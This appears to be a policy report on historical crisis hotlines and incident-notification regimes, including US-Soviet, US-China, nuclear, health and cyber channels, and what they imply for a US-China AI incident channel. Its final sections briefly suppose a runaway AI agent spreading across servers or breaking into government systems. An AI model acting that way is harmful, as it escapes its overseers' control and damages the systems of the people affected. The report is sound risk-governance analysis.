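Leaders used the hotline during the wars of 1967 and 1973, but this does not show that either crisis would have ended worse without it. Many writers nonetheless consider the hotline very valuable. The official history says it "has proved its worth", and Ronan Mainprize, in The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic*, calls it essential to slowing the erosion of relations. Both cite the two wars as evidence.

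Mutual deterrence, each side's fear that the other would answer a nuclear attack in kind, is a strong rival explanation for the absence of war. Johnson and Kosygin would have wanted to avoid a nuclear war even without a teleprinter. Deterrence does not explain as well why there were fewer naval incidents after 1972. Both sides had been able to destroy each other for years while their ships were colliding, and that ability changed little between 1971 and 1974.

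Détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers in the early 1970s, is a better explanation for the naval improvement. Moscow accepted the talks as relations warmed and signed the agreement at a summit, so Soviet captains may have behaved better because their leaders wanted good relations. The end of American involvement in Vietnam probably also helped. Winkler lists that war among the reasons the two fleets had met so often, and fewer meetings would reduce incidents whatever the rules.

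Neither of these explains everything. The fleets met at sea in great numbers in October 1973 and still avoided a serious incident. Détente was over by 1980, yet the navies kept meeting, and Lehman reported that complaints still changed behaviour. He was describing his own service's work, but he served in an administration deeply suspicious of Moscow and had no obvious motive to flatter the Soviet navy. Pedrozo's figures cover only the first two years, so it is unclear how much of the early fall in incidents lasted. The agreement most likely did make encounters at sea safer, with early help from détente.

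The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement covered the high seas, so it did less to prevent clashes in territorial waters. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships that were asserting a right to sail through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The two governments had to negotiate a separate understanding about such passages.

The most serious failures came in 1983. On 26 September, Soviet satellites falsely detected incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. The 1971 agreement covered such alarms if they could create a risk of nuclear war, but there is no public sign that Moscow told Washington about this one, and the episode became widely known only in the 1990s. In November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet officials feared that it was cover for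 a real attack. Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. Neither side is known to have used the hotline.

A channel helps little if the frightened side stays silent. In 1983, Soviet officials had reasons not to reveal that their warning satellites were faulty or that they suspected an attack. American officials did not understand until later how alarmed some people in Moscow had been, so they had no reason to send reassurance. The hotline worked better in 1967, when both leaders could see the same war. The naval review took place as usual in 1983, but the officers' remit was to discuss ships and aircraft, not their governments' fear of a nuclear attack.

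The hotline's supporters hoped it could help end a nuclear war as well as prevent one, but a Harvard group warned in 1983 that it might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange".

### After the invasion of Ukraine

Washington and Moscow kept exchanging New START data after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, even after Putin had put his nuclear forces on heightened alert. A year later Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, and by March 2023 Russia had stopped sending the notices the treaty required, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Washington then had to rely more on its own intelligence. The State Department judged that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the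 warhead limit for part of the year. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Some launch notices continued. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on governments to give at least 24 hours' warning before launching long-range missiles and space rockets. Russia's Foreign Ministry replied that the appeal did not concern Russia, which already gave the United States such notices on a reciprocal basis, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT. If this is accurate, Moscow stopped the notices that helped Washington check a treaty but kept those that prevent a test launch from being mistaken for an attack. This makes sense for a government that wants to punish its rival without putting itself in more danger.

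The Incidents at Sea Agreement was under strain well before 2022. Its reviews had lapsed for several years at a time, although the two sides met in July 2017. That February, a Russian attack aircraft had flown within 200 yards of the USS Porter in the Black Sea at more than 500 knots. At the agreement's fiftieth anniversary in May 2022, Winkler noted that the war in Ukraine could justify withdrawing from it, but argued that its negotiators had designed it for such times. In November 2024, the Kremlin's spokesman said that the secure hotline between the presidents existed but was not in use.

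### Conditions that favoured use

| Channel | Routine traffic | Regular meetings | Best-documented use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotline | Hourly test messages | None fixed in 1963 | 20 messages in June 1967 |
| Accidents agreement | Launch notices | Only when both sides agreed to consult | No well-documented accident notice |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Signals between ships, complaints through attachés | Yearly | Reviews held each year from 1980 to 1983, despite bad relations |
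| Risk Reduction Centers | Notices required by treaties | At least yearly | 23,609 New START notices by April 2022 |

Shared fear led the two governments to agree to set up channels. In July 1962 the Soviet Union supported better communication between leaders, but only as part of its programme for general disarmament. The Cuban crisis followed in October, and by April 1963 Moscow was willing to accept a hotline separately. But fear did not guarantee that the governments would use the channels, as 1983 showed, when fear was also high.

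Narrow scope helped the channels survive disputes about other issues. The naval talks left out Afghanistan, and even left minimum distances unsettled because the two sides could not agree on them. The drawback was that the navies had no fixed limit to cite when Russian aircraft began making very close passes decades later.

It also mattered who ran the channels. Naval officers could discuss a near-collision as a question of seamanship, and the Soviet navy had its own reasons to protect the talks. Pedrozo points out that the talks gave it a relationship with its American counterpart that the Soviet army lacked, which raised its standing at home. Staff at the Centers sent notices as part of their job, whereas a president had to decide that a situation was grave enough to use the hotline, knowing that the other side would read meaning into the decision.

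Routine messages kept the equipment working and the staff in practice, but the two governments needed something to report. The Centers were busy because treaties required thousands of notices, and much of that traffic ended when Russia suspended New START. A similar office without an agreed list of events to report would probably get little use.

Regular reviews gave each side a reason to keep talking after a violation. Cifrino's argument in 1980 worked because a meeting was already scheduled, so staying away would itself have been a hostile act. The accidents agreement, by contrast, had no scheduled meeting where one government could ask the other why it had not reported something.

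Four channels between the same two governments are not enough evidence to determine which of these conditions mattered most, especially since the busiest channels had several of them at once. The Cold War channels also had an advantage that an AI channel would lack. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that the Centers carried notices from governments about their own actions and weapons. A Soviet officer writing a launch notice could get the information he needed from his own ministry, without waiting for a private company to report it.

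## Why have crisis lines between Washington and Beijing so often gone unanswered?

The United States and China have had a telephone line between their leaders since 1998 and another between their defence ministries since 2008. In most of their crises, American officials could not reach a Chinese counterpart for hours or days. An AI incident channel would connect the same two governments, so it matters whether the delays came from slow procedures or from a Chinese decision not to talk.

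### Two telephone lines and a yearly meeting

President Bill Clinton and Chinese leader Jiang Zemin announced the leaders' line in 1997. Clinton said it would "make it easier to confer at a moment's notice", according to *Another "Hotline" with China Isn't the Answer* (Morris and Marcrum, 2022). The two foreign ministers announced that they had established it in April 1998.

That January the two defence ministries had signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, usually called the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It provides for meetings but not for a telephone line or rules of conduct for ships. An admiral or general leads each delegation to the annual meeting, the two countries take turns as host, and they choose the agenda by consensus. Working groups of specialists study particular problems. The delegations sign a summary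 in both languages and keep the details of their talks confidential. Either government can ask for a special meeting, but the other has to agree. In 2014 the two countries added non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

The Defense Telephone Link took years to negotiate. David Sedney signed the agreement for the Pentagon in Shanghai on 29 February 2008. Defence Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April and congratulated China's defence minister on his recent promotion, according to *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (Baker, 2008). A former American defence official told Defense News (2009) that the link was largely symbolic because the leaders already had a line.

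The link's 48-hour notice rule applies to ordinary calls. A later annex on military crises, published by the USC US-China Institute, lets either side request a crisis call without advance notice. The other side should accept or decline in writing within 24 hours, and it can offer a different officer if the requested one is unavailable. The rules are voluntary, and although they would let two ministers talk within minutes, a government could also wait a day and then decline without breaking them.

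### Six crises

In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said the bombing was an accident. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that Jiang refused to take Clinton's call for several days and suspended contacts between the two militaries.

Accounts of the next crisis disagree about what calls Washington made and whether Beijing answered them. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. Freeman and McFarland write that China's Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher. Morris and Marcrum write that China answered no calls for 24 hours and that the leaders' hotline was not used. Elmgren and Koh say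 that calls on that hotline went unanswered, while Mainprize, in The National Interest, says China snubbed all twelve American calls.

The first two accounts are more credible. Morris and Marcrum quote John Keefe, who worked at the embassy and called it "the day of phone calls not returned". Both reported delays could be accurate if the Foreign Ministry replied to Prueher after 12 hours and other officials stayed silent for longer. Mainprize's version is hard to reconcile with Prueher getting an answer, and Elmgren and Koh give no details of a call on the leaders' line. Washington probably never tried that line. If so, the 2001 incident is evidence that Chinese officials responded slowly through ordinary diplomatic channels, not that they ignored a hotline.

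In December 2016 a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The Americans radioed to ask for it back, and the Chinese crew acknowledged the messages but ignored the request. Both pairs of researchers think the Pentagon did not use the defence link, so there may have been no call for Beijing to refuse.

The exception was a call on 30 October 2020, in which General Mark Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. Critics later portrayed Milley as acting alone, but he told the Senate that Defence Secretary Mark Esper had directed the call, that eight people sat in on it, and that he reported on it within 30 minutes (transcribed by Rev, 2021). A book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa said Milley also called Li on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, according to OPB's *Milley defends calls to Chinese as effort to avoid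 conflict* (2021). Milley testified that the Chinese had requested that call on 31 December, before the attack.

When Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Milley and Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin failed to reach their Chinese counterparts. According to Elmgren and Koh, China did not formally suspend the defence link, but it cancelled several related military talks in retaliation.

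On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours US Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the defence link, and Wei declined. China's Defence Ministry later confirmed that it had refused the call, whereas Mainprize describes phones ringing in empty rooms. The ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue, according to Macau Daily Times' *'It just rang'* (2023).

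| Crisis | Dedicated line | What Washington wanted | Chinese response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belgrade, 1999 | Probably the leaders' line | To explain a bombing | Refused for several days |
| Hainan, 2001 | Probably not tried | Its crew and aircraft back | Ambassador waited about 12 hours |
| Drone, 2016 | Apparently not tried | Its drone back | Ignored radio messages |
| Fear of attack, 2020 | Defence link | To say that no attack was coming | Took the call |
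| Taiwan, 2022 | Probably the defence link | To keep a visit from escalating | No contact |
| Balloon, 2023 | Defence link | To explain a shooting-down | Refused |

Probably only four of the six crises tested a dedicated line, and Beijing answered in one of them. That is a poor record, though four cases are a small sample. The equipment worked. Sedney recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings, but on anything more sensitive they promised to check with their leaders and then "nothing would happen".

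### Why Beijing might not answer

Freeman and McFarland sum up one Chinese objection with the phrase "seatbelts for speeders". A driver who feels protected may drive faster, and American commanders may likewise sail and fly closer to China if they expect a phone call to contain any accident. Beijing wants those patrols to stop, and agreeing to rules for conducting them safely would seem like accepting them.

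The 2020 call is consistent with this objection, because Milley was promising restraint, not excusing an American operation. Freeman and McFarland argue that China keeps signing agreements despite the objection because it finds the negotiations useful for repairing relations after a crisis. Negotiations on the leaders' line followed a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait in 1996, and the two armed forces set up a working group on crisis communication in 2020, the year China expelled American journalists and each country closed one of the other's consulates. If they are right, China's agreement in September 2026 to set up an AI incident channel is weak evidence that it would use the channel.

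Morris and Marcrum think Beijing stays silent to gain leverage. They quote a 2020 textbook from China's military, the People's Liberation Army, which advises officers to "carefully design the way, channel, timing, and degree of information release" in a crisis. In their reading, China delays while it blames the other side, shows resolve and works out its strongest bargaining position. A textbook describes what officers might do, so it can't show why leaders refused a particular call. Still, the ministry's statement in 2023 did turn a refusal into a public complaint. Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, told senators that month that China opened and closed channels to show whether it was pleased with Washington.

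If Chinese commanders thought in October 2020 that an attack might be coming, delay would have been a bad tactic, because they had more to gain from listening to Milley than from leaving the Americans uncertain. The bargaining explanation therefore predicts that Beijing will stall when it thinks it can control a crisis and answer when it is afraid. Freeman and McFarland make the related point that the two governments may disagree about what counts as a crisis. China may have seen a possible American attack as a crisis and the loss of a balloon as an insult.

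Chinese scholars put more weight on military weakness. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and China lack the military balance that the United States and the Soviet Union had. Without deterrence that both sides find credible, he says, China can't be as open as the United States when the two build crisis mechanisms. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University writes that Beijing "prioritizes building its retaliatory capability over reassurance and risk reduction" and keeps a high level of secrecy. The logic is that a country with a smaller nuclear force is safer if its rival doesn't know exactly what it has or where. Information that would calm the rival might also help it plan a first strike.

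The imbalance existed in both 2020 and 2023, so it alone cannot explain why Beijing took one call and refused the other. But it suggests why the 2020 call was easy to take. The stronger country was revealing its intentions, and Li could learn something valuable without disclosing anything about China's forces.

Another explanation is that the officers who would answer lack permission to speak. According to Morris and Marcrum, PLA commanders can talk to a foreign military in a crisis only after civilian leaders have approved what they will say. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior official who spoke to foreigners on his own initiative could be accused of being under foreign influence. Agreeing on a position can take days. When Chinese vessels surrounded the American surveillance ship Impeccable in March 2009, the phone "just rang", recalled Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of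 the US Navy. The two militaries spoke roughly 24 hours later. Military sources told The Washington Times (2020) that the message had to go from the US command in the Pacific to the American embassy, then to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, and only then to the PLA.

The success in 2020 fits this explanation well, because Chinese leaders had time to prepare. CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021) reports that Milley and Li had already spoken in December 2019 and April 2020. Unofficial (Track 2) contacts had also passed China's fears to the Pentagon, so Milley had a good idea of what Li needed to hear. The second call took eight days to arrange even though China had asked for it, which may reflect slow approval on either side. But missing permission does not explain 2023, because Chinese leaders had already decided to refuse by the time the Defence Ministry gave its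 reason in public.

Finally, Beijing may regard crisis lines as a distraction from the real dispute. Freeman and McFarland report that Beijing sees Washington's failure to accept China's political system and respect its "core interests" as the "root cause" of instability. This explains well why China cancelled unrelated talks after Pelosi visited Taiwan. It does not explain well why Li took the call in autumn 2020, when relations were very poor and Washington had conceded nothing on the root causes.

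Slow approval probably explains many of the long waits, while whether Beijing answers at all probably depends largely on how much it values the call. In 2020 Washington had news that Chinese leaders badly wanted, whereas in 1999 and 2023 it was calling to explain things it had already done. With 2020 as the only success to study, no one can be sure that this difference was decisive, since the earlier contacts between Milley and Li may have mattered just as much.

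### Can narrow, regular talks last?

Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful because they look at the maritime meetings. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both see some practical or strategic value in it. They would model an AI dialogue on the 1998 agreement, with a coordinating group and specialist subgroups.

The record partly supports them. The two militaries were still meeting 28 years after they signed the agreement. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that they held a working group and the annual meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, where they reviewed how each side had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. They also agreed on an agenda for the 2027 working group. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the military command responsible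 for the Pacific, has said that the talks are designed only to improve safety and manage risk, not to resolve disagreements. That modest aim makes it easier for the two sides to keep meeting.

But the maritime talks stopped when relations were worst. The two militaries met in December 2021 and then not until April 2024, in Honolulu, as VOV World reported. They therefore held no talks between Pelosi's visit and the shooting-down of the balloon, or for more than a year afterwards. American and Soviet naval officers, by contrast, kept holding their yearly reviews after the invasion of Afghanistan. The US-China talks have so far resumed, but that is less useful than having them in place when a crisis starts. It is also unclear how much they have changed conduct at sea, since regular attendance does not show that dangerous encounters became rarer.

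Freeman and McFarland doubt that Beijing will answer quickly in an emergency, but they agree that talks help with routine contact and with repairing relations afterwards. Both pairs can be right, because a government may send officers to a meeting it approved months ago and still refuse an unexpected call. The disagreement matters when advocates assume that regular meetings will make officials answer emergency calls. The contacts before Milley's call make that assumption plausible, but more than two decades of maritime meetings did not get Austin a conversation in 2022 or 2023.

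Freeman and McFarland would therefore put more effort into contacts that are less likely to become targets of retaliation. One of their models is the low-profile talks that American and Chinese diplomats held from the 1950s, before their governments recognised each other. These talks helped reduce the risk of war at several points, though they may have amounted to "structured shouting matches". Freeman and McFarland also recommend unofficial meetings of retired generals and admirals, and an American coordinator for China who would stay in post when a new president took office.

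Military contacts had improved by the second half of 2026. In July the Pentagon official Alvaro Smith called communication between the two armed forces "stronger than it has been in years", according to Stars and Stripes (2026). But work on the crisis memorandum promised in September was slow. The Russian magazine Profile, relaying the South China Morning Post, said in mid-November that this time disagreements within the US administration were holding up the talks.

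### What carries over to AI incidents

Officials would also need permission to respond in an AI emergency, which could slow both governments. Asia Society finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating frontier models, let alone for talks with a rival about reducing their risks, and that China has a similar problem. The people with the authority to answer an alert may therefore not be the ones who understand it. Freeman and McFarland favour Ruhl's idea of a text system that lets an official confirm receipt without formally replying. The sender would then know that the message had arrived, but not how the other government would respond.

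The seatbelt objection should matter less for AI. A warning about a runaway AI agent does not imply that China accepts American patrols near its coast. Chinese officials might suspect that a channel would encourage American companies to take more risks. But Chinese companies build powerful models too, and each government would receive warnings about the other country's mistakes.

Whether Beijing tries to bargain will probably depend on the incident. If Washington learned that criminals had stolen a powerful model and were about to use it against banks in both countries, China would want to know, as it did in 2020. If an American company's agent had already broken into Chinese government systems, the call would be more like the one after the Belgrade bombing, with an American official trying to explain an accident to an angry government. But the bombing was over when Clinton called, so waiting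 did not add to the damage. An agent could still be spreading, which would give Beijing a reason to accept technical information even while its leaders refused to talk.

The gap between the two countries' best AI models is also much smaller than the military imbalance Hu describes. But Wu's point about secrecy still applies to any incident that would expose how a Chinese model works or how badly a company had secured it.

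Disputes over root causes could interrupt an AI channel as they did the maritime talks. Elmgren and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies because military contacts may be especially sensitive to political shocks. This may help, but in August 2022 China also suspended talks on climate change, a civilian subject on which the two governments had cooperated. American restrictions on AI chips would give Beijing another grievance, one much more closely related to the channel's subject.

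In these six crises, the Americans made almost all the calls. The clearest exception is China's request on 31 December 2020 for a second conversation with Milley. An AI incident channel would also need Chinese officials to call first to report a failure in a Chinese laboratory, and the history of these lines does not show whether they would.

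## What do warning systems for nuclear accidents, epidemics and cyberattacks show?

Governments have long had a duty to report their own nuclear accidents, under a 1986 convention, and outbreaks of disease, under the International Health Regulations. These systems resemble an AI incident channel more than a missile hotline does, because the danger may be accidental, may cross borders before anyone understands it, and will probably embarrass the government that reports it. Cyberattacks share these features. The United States set up communication links with Russia for cyber incidents in 2013 and made an agreement with China on commercial hacking in 2015.

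### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986, as BTA's *Chernobyl Nuclear Disaster Reaches 40-Year Mark* (2026) recounts. Moscow made no public announcement for almost 68 hours, although Soviet authorities knew enough to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat on Sunday.

Sweden raised the alarm after radiation monitors at the gate of the Forsmark nuclear plant went off on Monday morning as employees were leaving. The plant's managers sent most of the staff away in case their own reactors were leaking. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes how a defence laboratory then narrowed down the source. The laboratory ran a network of air samplers to check for secret nuclear tests, and its latest sample contained a mix of isotopes that pointed to a reactor accident. Weather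 data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m., three hours after the first alert, the laboratory had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. Time reported that Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything was wrong, until a newsreader in Moscow read out a four-sentence statement at 9 p.m.

Governments responded by adopting the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna in September 1986. China signed on the first day. The Nuclear Energy Agency's summary of the convention lists 136 parties.

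The duty applies when an accident at a reactor, fuel plant, waste site or similar facility releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The government must notify the IAEA and any country that might be affected "forthwith". It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather. It must also send updates and answer questions as far as it reasonably can. Every party must keep a contact point available at all times. The duty also covers accidents at private companies under a government's jurisdiction, and an AI agreement would have to cover these too.

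The convention has some large gaps. It sets no numerical threshold for "significance", so the government that had the accident decides whether the duty to notify applies. Nuclear weapons are not on the list of facilities and activities, and notification is optional for accidents outside that list. If a government does not notify others, another party can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any country can opt out of both when it joins.

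### How well governments have complied

The earthquake that led to the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant struck at 05:46 UTC on 11 March 2011. The IAEA (2011) told its board that it had reached Japan's contact point by 07:21 and had posted a first message for other governments at 08:06. This was a fast start but an easy case, because nobody could have hidden a magnitude 9 earthquake, and the IAEA's own seismic centre had alerted its staff before they spoke to Japan. Six days later, the agency's head flew to Tokyo and stressed the need for timely official information. Japan also supplied its information under the convention's voluntary article rather than its binding one.

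Russia's response to a leak in 2017 was much less open. That autumn, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope not normally found in air. The IAEA asked its members for measurements and received about 400, according to ASN's *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*. European regulators traced the most plausible source to an area of Russia between the Volga and the Urals. ENSREG's *Release of Ruthenium-106* reports that a Russian institute set up an international commission, which met twice without reaching a joint conclusion on the source. The Europeans asked about taking on-site measurements and got no positive answer. A later study pointed to the Mayak reprocessing plant, but Mayak and Russian officials deny responsibility, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019).

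The concentrations were too low to endanger the public, so even if Mayak was the source, Russia could argue that it had no duty to notify anyone. Russia took a similar position after an explosion at a navy test range in 2019, when monitors abroad asked for radiation data. A deputy foreign minister called sharing data from Russian monitoring stations "entirely voluntary", and the organisation that runs the network agreed that sharing was not binding, as ABC News reported.

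No accident since 1986 has spread radiation across borders on Chernobyl's scale, so it is unclear whether a government with a strong motive to hide such an accident would obey the convention. Smaller cases suggest that governments use the discretion the convention gives them.

### The International Health Regulations, step by step

China was slow to report the outbreak of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, in 2002 and 2003. This helped persuade members of the World Health Organization (WHO) to rewrite their rules in 2005. The new regulations are legally binding and work as follows:

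1. Local health officials pass reports of unusual illness upwards, and national officials assess every urgent report within 48 hours.
2. The officials apply a test. They must always report four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other events they ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread abroad, and whether it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Two yeses make it notifiable.
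3. The country's focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour, notifies WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.
4. WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as news stories or messages from doctors. It has to ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the government will not cooperate and the risk is serious enough, WHO may tell other countries what it knows.
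5. WHO's director-general takes advice from a committee of experts and decides whether to declare an international emergency.

The test is much clearer than the one in the nuclear convention. A health official can answer its four questions in an afternoon, and another government can later check the answers. Officials also use the system constantly. Slides from WHO (2023) show that its staff pick out about 1,000 relevant signals and identify 35 new events in an average month.

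The 24-hour clock starts only when officials finish their assessment, so a government that doesn't want to report can keep assessing. In Britain, the focal point reports a confirmed case of an always-notifiable disease within 24 hours of confirmation, once the health ministry has signed off. For anything else, officials first judge the likely international impact, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. A WHO compilation of proposals (2023) shows that the United States, Russia, India, Malaysia and New Zealand all proposed adding a 48-hour limit on assessment to the article on notification. The amended article, as reproduced by the Council of the EU, does not include one.

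### The first weeks of COVID-19

WHO learned of the outbreak from public sources. On 31 December 2019, its staff found a notice from the health commission in Wuhan, China, about cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, and a report on a disease-alert website. On 1 January they asked the Chinese government to verify the outbreak. It replied on 3 January, a day or so late, and reported 44 cases.

The rule on unofficial reports therefore worked. WHO had an alert within a day of the first public notice, and other governments heard about the outbreak in the first week of January. The system worked less well after that. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but no sequence became public until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released one, apparently without official permission. China did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. WHO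 declared an emergency on 30 January, when 18 countries outside China already had cases.

Some of the concealment was local. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the disease, and city officials had their own reasons to avoid alarming Beijing. The regulations bind the national government, which can't report what lower officials keep from it.

It is hard to say how much an earlier and fuller warning would have helped. Many governments did little in February, after WHO had declared an emergency, and might have wasted extra weeks in January too. But countries that acted early, such as Taiwan and South Korea, could have used the virus's genetic sequence and the news about transmission sooner.

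WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The date is one year later for the few that had not accepted an earlier set of amendments (WHO, 2024). The amendments add a higher level of alert, called a "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They also create a committee that can help countries comply but can't punish them. WHO still can't send inspectors without the host government's consent. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026, so the new rules do not bind one of the two leading AI powers.

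### The 2013 cyber links between Washington and Moscow

In June 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on three links meant to keep either government from mistaking a cyber incident for an attack, according to the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* (2013). Their computer emergency teams would regularly exchange technical data about malicious software that seemed to come from the other country. The existing Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry formal questions about serious incidents, and a secure telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. The two governments also planned a working group on cyber threats, but it belonged to a joint commission that Washington suspended in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea.

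The best-known use of the link between the Risk Reduction Centers came in 2016, after Russian hackers had stolen and leaked emails from the Democratic Party and while someone was probing state election systems. President Barack Obama confronted Vladimir Putin in person in September, and his national security adviser, Susan Rice, gave the Russian ambassador a written warning on 7 October. The message through the link came last, on 31 October according to press accounts. Rice told the Senate Intelligence Committee that she did not see using the link as an escalation. It was an official channel, and Russia often objected that Washington was not using official channels.

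The committee knew of eight messages, four from each side, and only three had any substance. The Americans sent a warning and technical details of the hacking. Moscow denied any connection and said some of the same activity had also hit Russia. *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) reports that a senior intelligence official told NBC the American message was "muddled" because it gave no clear warning about consequences. There is no public evidence that hackers changed any votes on election day, but it is unclear whether Russia ever planned to.

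The exchange is a poor test of the links, because Washington used a channel meant for clearing up misunderstandings to accuse Moscow of a deliberate operation. Elmgren and Koh would keep clearly hostile acts by a state out of an AI channel and handle them through other mechanisms. The three years before 2016 may be better evidence, because press reports said that the Obama administration had never used the cyber line before that exchange. If that was also true of the technical exchanges, the two governments had set up a system for routine data and sent none. But the reports may have meant only that the president had never used the line.

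### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on 25 September 2015 that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies. It also set up regular talks on cybercrime and a hotline for resolving problems with requests for help. Unlike the nuclear and health rules, the agreement required a change in conduct, and outsiders could partly check compliance because private security firms were already tracking Chinese hackers.

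One of these firms, the American company FireEye, studied 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. Lawfare's reading of FireEye's chart gives 60 to 70 active break-ins a month in 2014 and fewer than 10 a month from the autumn of 2015. The chart apparently counts a break-in in every month it lasts, which would explain why the monthly figures are so high for a total of 262. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 percent in two years and reported that China seemed to be keeping its promise.

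The timing makes it hard to credit the agreement with the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met, and had mostly happened by the time they did. FireEye offered three other causes. Xi was bringing scattered military hacking units under central control, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to use state resources for private business. Security firms had publicly exposed Chinese operations since 2013. And in May 2014 the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some US officials credited those charges.

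The charges fit the timing best, since the decline started within weeks of them, but the military reforms began at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The threat of sanctions in August and September 2015 probably helped produce the agreement itself. Some of the decline may not be real, because FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks and hackers who became stealthier would have appeared to stop.

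The agreement may have helped keep the numbers low for a while, but it did not end the theft. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan in the nine months after the summit, although it could not always tell commercial theft from military spying. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men with stealing from technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. American officials said China had broken its promise, which Beijing denied. The two countries had begun a trade war that year, so China had less to gain from restraint and Washington had more reason to complain. But the charges described a campaign that went back to about 2014, so some hackers had apparently never stopped. Some of the hacking may have moved from the military to a more careful civilian agency.

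### What makes a state report bad news

A government that has had an accident has to weigh reporting it against hiding it. If it reports, it pays a cost *C* in blame and lost trade but receives help worth *H*. If it hides the accident, it pays nothing unless outsiders find out. The chance of that is *p*, and the government would then pay *C* plus a further penalty *D* for the cover-up. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

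*C* − *H* < *p* × (*C* + *D*).

With invented values of 100 for *C*, 10 for *H* and 50 for *D*, the government does better to report only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 60 percent. If other countries cut the blame to 50, the threshold drops to 40 percent. If they also raise the help to 30, it drops to 20 percent. The formula leaves out the harm that secrecy does to the government's own people, which is often the best reason to report. It also treats a government as one person, when the official who decides may be fired over an accident that does the country little harm.

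Moscow probably broke its silence over Chernobyl mainly because Sweden had detected the cloud, since it spoke that same day. China likewise responded in January 2020 after WHO asked about a public online notice. But outsiders have to identify the source as well as detect the damage. In 2017 they could trace the ruthenium only to a region, so Russia could deny everything.

A clear threshold works mainly through *D*. A government that fails to report a case of smallpox has plainly broken a rule, but one that fails to report a small radioactive leak can say that it judged the leak insignificant. Clear rules also protect officials who send notices, because they can say the rules required it.

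Help is the weakest part of these systems. The IAEA has a separate convention on assistance. Japan did not invoke it in 2011, although more than a dozen countries offered to help. A rich country may not need much from others. Help would matter more in an AI emergency if another government could do something the reporting government couldn't, such as shutting down servers in its territory that a runaway agent was using.

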